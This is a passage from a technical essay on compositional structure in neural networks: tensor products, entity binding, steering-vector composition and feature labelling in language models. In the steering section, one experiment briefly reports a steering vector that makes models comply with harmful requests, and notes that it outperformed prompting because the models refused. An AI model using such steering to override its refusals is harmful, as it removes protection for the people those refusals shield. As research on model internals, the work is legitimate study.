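Such experiments need a proposal for how a vector could have parts. Adding up one vector for each word gives the same result for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), both sentences add up to (1, 1), leaving out the verb they share. Adding vectors for the roles doesn't help. If the agent, who does the loving, is also (1, 0) and the patient, who is loved, is (0, 1), both sentences add up to (2, 2). The sum doesn't show which person has which role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

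In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called tensor product representations. Each structure consists of roles and the fillers that occupy them. Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a matrix that binds the two. Adding the matrices for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole sentence. In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix.

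| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | John ⊗ agent = [1 0; 0 0] | Mary ⊗ agent = [0 0; 1 0] |
| Patient | Mary ⊗ patient = [0 0; 0 1] | John ⊗ patient = [0 1; 0 0] |
| Sum of the two products | [1 0; 0 1] | [0 1; 1 0] |
| Plain sum of the names | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Multiplying a sentence's matrix by the agent vector recovers the agent, which is (1, 0) for "John loves Mary" and (0, 1) for "Mary loves John". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows that this operation, called unbinding, can recover every filler exactly if no role vector is a linear combination of the others. If the role vectors are not perpendicular, the matrix is multiplied by a separate unbinding vector for each role, whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with the others. Unbinding is linear, so a linear probe that identifies the subject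 of a sentence may be doing the same thing.

A transformer's states are lists of numbers rather than matrices, and nobody expects roles as tidy as (1, 0). McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore allow a linear map W and a constant b:

state = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here the f's are fillers and the r's are roles. The map can stretch and rotate the matrix until no individual number has an obvious meaning.

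### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't really present in the network. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", but a network that uses tensor products contains only the final sum. They argued that the separate products are steps in a theorist's calculation, so they can't cause or explain what the network does.

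The numbers make this objection look quite strong. The matrix for "John loves Mary" is the sum of John ⊗ agent and Mary ⊗ patient, but it also has other decompositions:

[1 0; 0 1] = ½ (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) + ½ (1, −1) ⊗ (1, −1)

Nothing in the matrix itself favours John and Mary over (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Editing a representation can give us a reason to prefer one decomposition over another. Replacing John with Mary in John ⊗ agent gives the matrix for "Mary loves Mary", which is a possible sentence. Replacing the first (1, 1) with John in the other decomposition gives [1 0; −0.5 0.5], which doesn't correspond to any sentence. If a network responds to the first kind of edit as it would to the same change in the sentence itself, that is a good reason to treat John and Mary as parts of the representation.

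Soulos, McCoy and colleagues made such edits in a recurrent network in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019). The network translated commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions and got 98.47% of test commands right. A second network learned to approximate the first network's internal vectors with tensor products, and learned which roles to use. When the researchers fed these approximations back into the first network, its output was right 94.83% of the time, compared with at most 44% for approximations that used hand-designed roles.

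Soulos and colleagues then subtracted the product for "opposite" in its role and added the product for "around" in the same role, a procedure they called constituent surgery. The output changed from two left turns and a jump to a repeated pattern of turning and jumping, the correct translation of "jump around left". The output was usually still correct after up to five such replacements in a row.

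McCoy and colleagues applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. Their 31 kinds of edit had the intended effect 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits changed a filler. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and this kind of edit worked in 97.8% of cases. Others changed a role. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject made the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked in 98.0% of cases and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%.

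Changing a word's role worked much less well when the researchers edited only the state at that word than when they also edited the states at later words. This suggests that the model spreads information about structure across several positions. Changing a filler worked almost as well when they edited only the state at its own position.

These results are harder to dismiss than a successful swap found with distributed alignment search. McCoy and colleagues trained their vectors only to match the model's states, never to change its output, so the training had no direct incentive to find a parasite feature. They also tested whether each filler–role pair was a separate item, such as a single code for "cats as subject". In tests with letters, for instance, they left out every example with C in third place when fitting the vectors and then checked sequences that had it there. If the codes for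 different pairs were unrelated, nobody could do better than guess how to assign the letters to the unfamiliar positions. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance of guessing right is

1 / n!

or about 17% for three pairs. Almost all the networks did clearly better than this, including GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

On an interventionist view of causation, this largely answers Fodor and McLaughlin, because changing one part while holding the others fixed has a predictable effect. However, it doesn't show how the later layers use the parts. If the equation fitted perfectly, the edited state would be identical to the one the new sentence normally produces, so later layers that handled the new sentence correctly would pass the test even if they had a separate response for each sentence. Applying Evans's damage test to those layers would give more direct evidence of how they use the parts.

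### Effects that combine without adding up

Tensor products add the parts of a state together, but the effects of the parts on the output need not add. For example, the equality check from the hierarchical equality task outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | Change from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | – |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

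Changing either input alone flips the output from 1 to 0, but changing both leaves it at 1. If the effects were additive, changing both would lower the output by 2. The effects are still compositional, since the two inputs and the rule fully determine the result.

The arithmetic problem −2 + 3 × −4 shows the same thing. Changing 3 to 8 lowers the answer by 20, and changing −4 to 5 raises it by 27. These effects add up to an increase of 7, but making both changes raises the answer by 52, from −14 to 38. A researcher who tested for composition by adding up the separate effects would wrongly conclude that the model fails to combine the two numbers. The right test compares the model's output after both changes with the output the proposed algorithm predicts.

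Additive effects don't guarantee much composition either. If a model's output were a linear function of the sum of its word vectors, the effects of all words would add perfectly, but the model could not distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Most tests of systematicity look only at outputs. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that such tests don't address Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. A model is behaviourally systematic if it handles new combinations of familiar words, and representationally systematic if its internal states are built from reusable parts. It can be hard to infer either property from the other.

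A model may score well because the test is too easy. Robert Hadley distinguished levels of systematicity in 1994. At the weakest level, every word in a new sentence has already appeared in the same grammatical position during training. At the strongest, words appear in positions where the learner has never seen them, for example when "hedgehog" is an object but was only a subject in training. Vegner and colleagues find that many benchmarks test only weaker levels. The problem is worse for large language models, because researchers usually don't know which sentences the models saw in training.

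A bad score is also ambiguous, since a model may have systematic representations and fail to use them. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that got new combinations wrong even though researchers could decode the variables it needed for them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training might instead produce compositional representations only for combinations that occur in the training data. If "hedgehog" never appears as an object, training may not teach the model to represent it properly in that role.

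The dispute about whether networks have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge centres on a 2023 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. They trained a small transformer on many artificial languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The transformer learned to interpret new combinations from a few examples, and Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to the challenge.

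Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same network on 100 new expressions in one of the study's languages, varying which word stood for which colour. It was always right on 51 expressions, always wrong on 25 and inconsistent on the rest. On one expression, accuracy was 62% when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, though the choice of colour should make no difference. The network could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, as in training, but not once or nine times.

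Woydt, Wüst and colleagues found similar errors in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025). The network sometimes treated a word for "twice" as "three times", and its success rate on the hardest test language was 41%. They also found that 179 of the 200 languages in the validation set used combinations of rules that had already appeared in training.

These failures are convincing evidence that Lake and Baroni's network isn't reliably systematic. But a small transformer with a fixed vocabulary is weak evidence for the conclusions both papers draw about neural networks in general. The failures also concern behaviour, so they don't show that the network's states lack reusable parts. Woydt and colleagues say that establishing systematicity requires either inspecting a model's representations or testing it on a wide range of unfamiliar inputs.

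Systematicity is harder to explain. Goodale and Mascarenhas write that researchers have so far explained it with networks only by strongly constraining the architecture. McCoy and colleagues' results count partly against this, because tensor product structure appeared in several ordinary architectures without such constraints. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, a representation without positions fitted well. Networks therefore seem to develop roles when the task requires them. But nobody has yet given the kind of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, which would show why training should lead to this solution rather than a long list.

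### A family of changes

Most of the edits described above change one thing. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) sets a stricter condition, which is that a whole family of changes must carry over to the representation, including the way the changes combine. Suppose a network represents a situation s by the state ψ(s), and let τ be a change to the situation. There must then be an operation ρ(τ) on states such that

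ρ(τ)ψ(s) = ψ(τs)

and, for any two changes,

ρ(τ₂τ₁) = ρ(τ₂)ρ(τ₁)

where τ₂τ₁ means making change τ₁ first and τ₂ second.

For example, swapping the agent and patient in "John loves Mary" and then replacing the agent with Sue gives "Sue loves John", while making the changes in the opposite order gives "Mary loves Sue". The operations on states have to reproduce both results. They do with the tensor products in the table, because swapping exchanges the two columns of the matrix and replacing the agent overwrites the first column with Sue's vector.

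With plain sums, no operation can replace the agent. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same state, (1, 1), but after the change they should become "Sue loves Mary" and "Sue loves John", whose states differ. Sun shows that the operation exists exactly when this never happens:

if ψ(s₁) = ψ(s₂), then ψ(τs₁) = ψ(τs₂)

Swapping agent and patient satisfies this condition for plain sums only because the swap leaves every sum unchanged. A researcher therefore also has to check which changes alter the representation.

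If the condition holds for every change in the family, the rule for combining them follows automatically:

ρ(τ₂)ρ(τ₁)ψ(s) = ρ(τ₂)ψ(τ₁s) = ψ(τ₂τ₁s)

Researchers have fitted only approximations of these operations. When two edits work separately but fail in sequence, the cause may be the approximations rather than the representation.

Sun's evidence comes from colour in image networks, not from language. In one test, Sun took pairs of images that a network treated as nearly the same and shifted the hue of both by the same amount. Depending on the network, 25% to 46% of the pairs still matched afterwards. The chance rate was 1%, so the networks preserved much of the structure, but they fell far short of meeting the condition exactly. Sun also found that a random operation could score better than a properly fitted one on a common geometric measure while ruining the network's later behaviour.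 Researchers therefore need to test edits against what the network does when the input itself changes.

For a language model, a comparable test would apply two edits in sequence and compare the result with a sentence that contains both changes. Soulos and colleagues chained replacements in a similar way, but replacing words in different positions gives the same result in any order, so their chains don't test cases where order matters. Small errors also accumulate. If each edit to GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five would succeed about 60% of the time.

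## Evidence of composition in language models

Suppose a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model can output the city Bob lives in only if it keeps track of which country goes with which person. This linking, called binding, is a convenient test of composition because researchers can edit the link between a person and a country without changing either, then check whether the answer changes as it should.

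### Tags for people and countries

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this problem by adding a tag to each state:

state at a name = vector for the name + name tag k

state at a country = vector for the country + country tag k

When a text pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, the model gives "Alice" and "France" tag 1 and "Bob" and "Thailand" tag 2. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country with the same tag. The model can add these tags to the word vectors because each name and country has its own position in the text. If the word vectors were simply summed into one vector, the sum would not show which name had which role.

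Nobody can observe a tag on its own, so Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags. For countries, they averaged the states at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average state at the first, so that the countries themselves averaged out. Adding this difference to the state at "France" and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" swaps the tags. The table shows the results for LLaMA 30B, with accuracy measured against the original text.

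| Edit | Tags of Alice, Bob | Tags of France, Thailand | Expected city for Bob | Accuracy for first person, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Bangkok | 99%, 100% |
| Swap country tags | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | Paris | 0%, 3% |
| Swap name tags | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | Paris | 0%, 1% |
| Swap both | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Bangkok | 97%, 99% |

An accuracy near 0% means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the edits had only destroyed the binding, it would have guessed and been right about half the time. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers, which wouldn't have happened if each edit just favoured the wrong city. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

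The tags are also largely reusable across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tag differences with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own differences, 80% with those from a task about fruits, 71% with those from a task about coloured shapes, 47% with those from a task about biographies, and 31% with random vectors. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

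### One swap with four possible answers

Averaging over many names removes anything specific to one name, so this method could only find a tag of the form "second pair". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed a swap that can also detect other ways of finding the answer. It uses two texts, each of which lists what four people love and ends with a question about one of them:

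| Text | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | Tim |
| Source | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | Ann |

They ran the model on the source and copied its state at the last position into the base, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The new output depends on what the copied state contains:

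- If it contains "second pair", the answer is "jam".
- If it contains "the pair with Ann", the answer is "ale", because Ann loves ale in the base.
- If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the answer is "pie".
- If it contains nothing relevant, the answer is still "tea".

When Gemma 2 2B was given lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. The model relied more on the name in the question and on the pointer in this part of the list.

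A model that processes text from left to right needs something like a pointer to answer "Who loves pie?". The state at "Pete" can't contain "pie", which comes later, so the model can't search the names for one already linked to "pie".

The model could also have answered "pie" because the researchers had copied the finished answer. To test this, they changed the source so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't appear in the base. Copying the state from the same layer no longer produced the source's answer, but copying it from the next layer did. The earlier state must have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base.

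Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one formula:

score of item i = position term + name term + pointer term

The position term is a bell curve around the copied position, and the curve is wider when that position is in the middle of the list. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to a single item. On data not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using only the position term gave 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The formula is an approximation, because the mechanisms sometimes strengthen or suppress each other.

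Newer work divides binding information further. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the order-based and word-based parts in attention heads' queries and keys, then edits them separately and together. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) uses texts that give each entity several relations. Moving the state along two directions changes the predicted attribute in a grid-like pattern, where each cell stands for one combination of entity and relation.

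### Bindings that a model can't use

A model may hold a binding that only some of its later computations can use. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters with different traits. While the model processed text about one character, a probe could decode that character's trait and the previous character's. The probe's weights for the two traits were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.11), so the model stores them along largely perpendicular directions.

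The model uses the information about the previous character to answer "Who came after Alice?" but not "What is the tall person's name?", although the answer to the second question can also be decoded from that information. For that question, the model attends back to the words that originally described the tall person.

This is usually harmless, but it may explain why many models fail when asked what Bob prepares in "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." The correct answer is "drinks", but the sentence structure encourages a model to store two bindings at the word "food", one for Alice and one for Bob. The open models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested scored close to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do the task, perhaps because they bind more flexibly.

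### From an interval to a month

Some tasks require a model to work out something that the text never states. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used prompts about dates. In a typical one, an event lasts from January 13 to March 13, and the model has to complete a second period of the same length that starts on May 13. With A, B and C for January, March and May, the calculation is

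interval = B − A = March − January = 2 months

answer = C + interval = May + 2 months = July

The unstated intermediate result is therefore a length of time, not a month. To find it, the researchers varied the three months independently and split the state at the last position into

state = mean + parts for A, B and C + parts for AB, BC and CA + part for ABC

The AB part is what depends on the first two months jointly:

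AB part = average state over all C − mean − A part − B part

The interval can't appear in the A part. If the first month is January and the second varies over the whole year, every interval occurs equally often, so knowing that the first month is January doesn't help predict the interval.

Llama-3.1-8B put the correct month among its top three predictions 85.4% of the time. The experiments below changed one part of the state at one layer.

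| Part of the state | What it varies with | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AB | The interval, B − A | Removing it harms accuracy most at layers 15–17. Steering starts to work at layers 14–15 and is strongest at 15–17. |
| ABC | The answer, C + B − A | Removing it harms accuracy from about layer 18 on, which is also where steering starts to work. |
| BC and CA | The differences C − B and A − C | Removing either has little effect at any layer. |

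To steer the model, the researchers averaged the AB parts of all prompts with the same interval. They subtracted the average for the actual interval and added the average for another one. For example, replacing two months with six should change the answer from July to November. For the later layers, they did the same with the ABC part, averaged over all prompts with the same answer.

When the researchers removed the AB part at layer 15, the ABC part no longer appeared in later layers. This is good evidence that the model forms the interval and then uses it to compute the answer. Replacing the AB part with one from prompts about hours, such as an interval from one o'clock to three o'clock, restored most of the lost accuracy, which a code for particular pairs of months couldn't do. The steering results for the answer are less informative, since a vector that works from layer 18 on might do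 little more than promote the name of a month.

The interventions were necessary to show that the model hardly uses the BC and CA parts for this task, because these parts are as neatly organized by the difference between two months as the AB part is. Control experiments suggest that such patterns can arise simply because two months appear in the same prompt.

Language models don't always compute intermediate results when a task seems to call for them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines models on texts in which the contents of boxes change. The models tended to gather the relevant information about a box when asked about it, rather than keep an updated record of every box.

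### Evidence that two phrases are interchangeable

Whether a model develops a reusable intermediate state depends partly on its training data. Suppose Ann's mother and Tom's sister are both Sue. If the training data contain "Ann's mother is a nurse" and "Tom's sister is a nurse", that is some evidence that the two phrases are interchangeable. A model that then learns that Ann's mother is 40 can infer that Tom's sister is 40, without ever seeing Sue's name.

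Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, call such phrases functionally equivalent. The strength of the evidence, k, is the number of contexts in which both phrases appear and give the same result. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on tasks of the form

answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

In the example, x₁ is Ann, x₂ is "mother", f₁ gives Sue, and x₃ asks for her job or age. The actual tasks used random symbols and random functions, so the models couldn't rely on outside knowledge. To measure whether the model had a unified state for each intermediate value, the researchers calculated

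gap = average similarity of states with the same intermediate value − average similarity of states with different values

With more shared contexts, the gap was larger and the models learned to answer new combinations sooner. Without any shared contexts, no clusters formed and accuracy stayed at chance. One shared context is enough in principle, but the models needed more.

Chang and colleagues also proved how many training examples a learner of this kind needs. With n different symbols, the number grows roughly as

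n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, and the measured exponent was 2.26. At that rate, doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as many examples. The exponent stayed about the same when the researchers made the model 20 times larger.

Unified states did not form when x₂ affected the answer both directly and through the intermediate value. In the family example, the answer might depend on who the person is and also on whether the question says "mother" or "sister", so the two phrases would not be interchangeable even though both refer to Sue. After very long training, a model reached 96% accuracy on this kind of task, but the gap for the intermediate value was close to zero. Its states formed a cluster for each combination of the intermediate value and x₂, which in the family example would mean there was no single pattern for "Sue". However, the model had seen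 most of the possible combinations in training, so its accuracy is weak evidence of composition.

### Role swaps and diverse data

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) show how much the variety of the data matters. Their models see an example like "dog cat cat" and must complete "sun moon" by the same rule. The example follows the pattern ABB, so the answer is "moon". If the example is "dog cat dog", which follows ABA, the answer is "sun".

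Li and Webb tried to swap the role of the example's last word by subtracting the average state for one pattern at that position and adding the average for the other. In a model trained on words that could fill either role, this changed the answer to that of the other rule in 98% of cases. In a model trained on words that were each always an A or always a B, the swap almost never worked. Both models were nearly perfect on ordinary test examples.

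Training on more rules had a similar effect to training on more varied words. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the swap worked 5% of the time after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. The swap also worked in modified transformers and even in plain MLPs, which have no attention. The training data made most of the difference in these networks, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed systematicity to the architecture of the mind.

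The failed swaps are harder to interpret than the successful ones. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) warns that directions based on differences between averages can miss binding information that a model stores in a non-linear form. An edit may also be too weak, so *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) includes a strength check in its test of role binding and treats a negative result as uninterpretable if the edit can't change the model's behaviour at all. Li and Webb do have some behavioural evidence. When they reversed the roles of the words at test time, models with a small vocabulary and fully biased training data failed, but models with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias.

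### A subnetwork that generalizes better

A network can contain a better solution than its outputs suggest. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, prepositional phrases described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". They then tested the models on sentences where the phrase described an indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The models correctly translated 99.9% of sentences of familiar types but only 47.0% of the new ones.

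Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subnetwork by learning which weights to switch off. The best subnetwork kept more than half of the weights in each layer and translated 91.4% of the new sentences correctly. To find out how, they erased information about sentence structure from its internal states. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced accuracy to almost zero. Erasing only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects reduced accuracy much less, although a compositional solution should need this information. They conclude that the subnetwork partly relies on a non-compositional method.

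The search used some examples of the new sentence type to choose the weights, so the 91.4% doesn't measure how the network would perform without that help. The erasure method also removes only linear information, but Kumon and Yanaka think this matters little because the same method was very effective when it erased all phrase boundaries.

The researchers also improved the training data by adding sentences in which relative clauses described indirect objects, which raised the whole network's accuracy on the new sentences by about 40 percentage points. Most of this gain disappeared when they erased the relevant sentence structure, which suggests that the added sentences had taught the model a more compositional solution.

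### Adding steering vectors

Another way to test composition is to add two steering vectors and see whether both have their usual effect. Earlier attempts had mixed results. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that these attempts often used the wrong layer and strength, so they first found the best setting for each vector alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

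They scored the results with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one component is low. For example, a model might score 0.9 for using the right language, 0.9 for brevity and 0.3 for relevance. The ordinary average is 0.7, but the harmonic mean is

3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) = 0.54

In all four models, steering with both a language vector and a vector that makes the model comply with harmful requests worked better than a prompt asking for both behaviors. The prompt was a weak baseline, though, because the models often refused. Language and conciseness were harder to combine, and steering usually did worse than a prompt. One example that Kang and colleagues count as successful is a short German answer to a question about how vaccination and herd immunity work. It leaves out herd immunity and reads, in English, "Vaccines protect against infections: – No infection: No illness, no pain."

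These experiments show that two effects can combine when each vector has its own layer. Kang and colleagues didn't test the same pairs at a single layer, so the experiments don't establish whether separate layers are necessary.

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, let the strength depend on the context instead. For each vector and layer, a small gate computes the strength α from the current state h:

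α = w · h + b

Suppose a value of 4 along some direction makes a model write German. A gate can add 3 when the value is 1 and nothing when it is already 4. Always adding 3 would push a value of 4 to 7.

Gurgurov and colleagues tested nine models on 126 combinations of a language and a behaviour, such as formality or humour. They didn't test conciseness. All the steering methods in the table use the same directions.

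| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |

The low score for constant strengths doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because this version steered every layer with the same strength. Joint training made the largest difference, but it also weakens the result as evidence of composition, because the gates learned from answers that already had both properties and could adjust to each combination. The separately trained gates are closer to a test of whether independent parts combine, and they did worse than prompting.

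### Do the parts have to be perpendicular?

Kang and colleagues found that vectors for different properties were nearly perpendicular, and they conjecture that this may be a prerequisite for combining them. The vectors for language and conciseness, which were harder to combine, were slightly less perpendicular than the others. But this overlap appeared in late layers, while the researchers added the vectors in early and middle ones. They also suspect that the overlap partly reflects how many tokens each language needs.

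The directions that Gurgurov and colleagues used were nearly perpendicular as well. Since these directions stayed fixed while the average score ranged from 49.6 to 82.5, their angles can't explain the difference. A small example shows how perpendicular vectors can interfere. Suppose steering for language raises x by 1, steering for conciseness raises y by 1, and a later unit computes

ReLU(x + y − 1)

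Starting from x = y = 0, either vector alone leaves this unit at 0, but both together raise it to 1, which could have a side effect that neither vector has by itself.

Compositional generalization doesn't strictly require perpendicular parts, because later layers can read overlapping directions separately, as in the unbinding of tensor products. If a model writes two properties along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, −0.75) recover the first without interference from the second. A theorem that the parts must be perpendicular would therefore need a further assumption, for example that the model reads and writes each property along the same direction.

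A theorem that requires linear parts would have to specify what counts as a part. If a state were just the sum of one vector for January and one for March, no linear readout could recover the interval between them, for the same reason that linear probes failed to recover the colours of Othello discs. Llama-3.1-8B therefore needs a term that depends on both months jointly. If such joint terms also count as parts, the requirement is trivial, because the decomposition that Arora and colleagues used is exact for any set of states, whether or not the model does anything compositional, and its parts are always perpendicular on average. The unused BC and CA parts satisfy both conditions as well as the part that carries the interval does.

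## Whether a human label states the causal role

In most of the experiments so far, researchers started with a name, such as "subject number" or "interval", and looked for a pattern that fits it. With a sparse autoencoder, they start with thousands of patterns and have to name each one. From a label such as "plural subject", we can predict both which texts give the pattern a high reading and how a high reading affects the output. Interpretability in this sense is a property of the label, and a label is right if both predictions hold.

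A label can correctly describe the inputs that activate a feature (here, a neuron or an autoencoder entry) but misdescribe its effect on the model's outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. The label "business competition" fits those sentences, but amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature seems to help the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", so a better label would be "war, when the topic is business".

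Two features can look alike in what activates them and what they directly promote, yet still do different things. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were active on the word "green" and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature fed mostly into later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours, so the researchers also asked for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the second feature then changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

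### Automatic labels and their scores

Nobody can label tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. The researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active.
2. A language model reads them and writes a description.
3. Using only this description, the language model sorts 20 new texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Half of them do.

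*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the usual formula:

score = texts sorted correctly / all texts

If the language model sorts 17 of 20 texts correctly, the score is 0.85; guessing gives 0.5 on average. In *Sparse Transformer*, neurons in a model designed to be interpretable had an average score of 0.866, compared with 0.565 for neurons in an ordinary small model.

Such scores depend on the choice of texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random pieces of text than on a mixture that includes the texts that activate a feature most strongly. A label may fit a feature's strongest activations but miss the weaker ones.

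The score doesn't measure what the feature does, whichever texts are used. A neuron's activation depends on its input, and its effect depends on the vector it adds to the residual stream. Setting that vector to zero would remove the effect, but the neuron would still activate on the same texts and get the same score.

Even an untrained model can produce high scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They mainly used a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees texts with certain words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. In the larger models, scores were similar for trained and random weights. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that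 gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A possible explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into similar states, so an autoencoder can learn an entry for a single word, such as "however", which is easy to label correctly. To check this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits for an entry that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It stayed low in the random networks but rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties.

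Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every score with the score for a random network, and measuring abstractness separately. They don't conclude that the entries from trained models are meaningless. The scores distinguished trained networks from random ones better in the smallest models.

### Labels based on outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to label a feature by what it does. Vocabulary projection compares the feature's vector with the output vector of every token and lists the tokens the feature most promotes or suppresses. Token change amplifies the feature while the model reads random texts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

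In the output-side test of a label, the model writes three sets of texts, one with the labelled feature amplified and two with other features amplified. A second language model then tries to pick the set that matches the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For autoencoder features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, the second model chose correctly in 49.2% of cases with labels based on activating texts, 56.5% with vocabulary projection and 54.9% with token change. On the input side, labels based on activating texts were usually better. Combining the methods gave the best results overall, though the paper describes the output test as fairly noisy.

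They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 entries whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 entries and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, one label was more general than the other, or the two described different parts of the feature's role, as with business and war.

However, a list of promoted tokens would not have distinguished the two "green" features. Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given question when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect, then scored the position of the right feature on a scale where 0 means it was ranked first and random ranking averages 0.5.

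| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given only the activating texts, Claude did little better than chance. Information about later features helped most, but even the best result was closer to chance than to a perfect score. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

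### Three labels for one pattern

Sometimes a few tests are enough to choose between labels. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it. Other bridges and landmarks activated the feature only weakly, which favors the label "Golden Gate Bridge" over "bridges" or "famous landmarks". Amplifying it made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to unrelated questions.

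Grammar is harder because the candidates almost always go together. Suppose a pattern has a high reading after "The keys to the cabinet" and a low one after "The key to the cabinet", and swapping it changes the verb. It could mean "plural subject", "the verb should be plural" or "a noun ending in s came earlier". Less typical sentences separate them on the input side:

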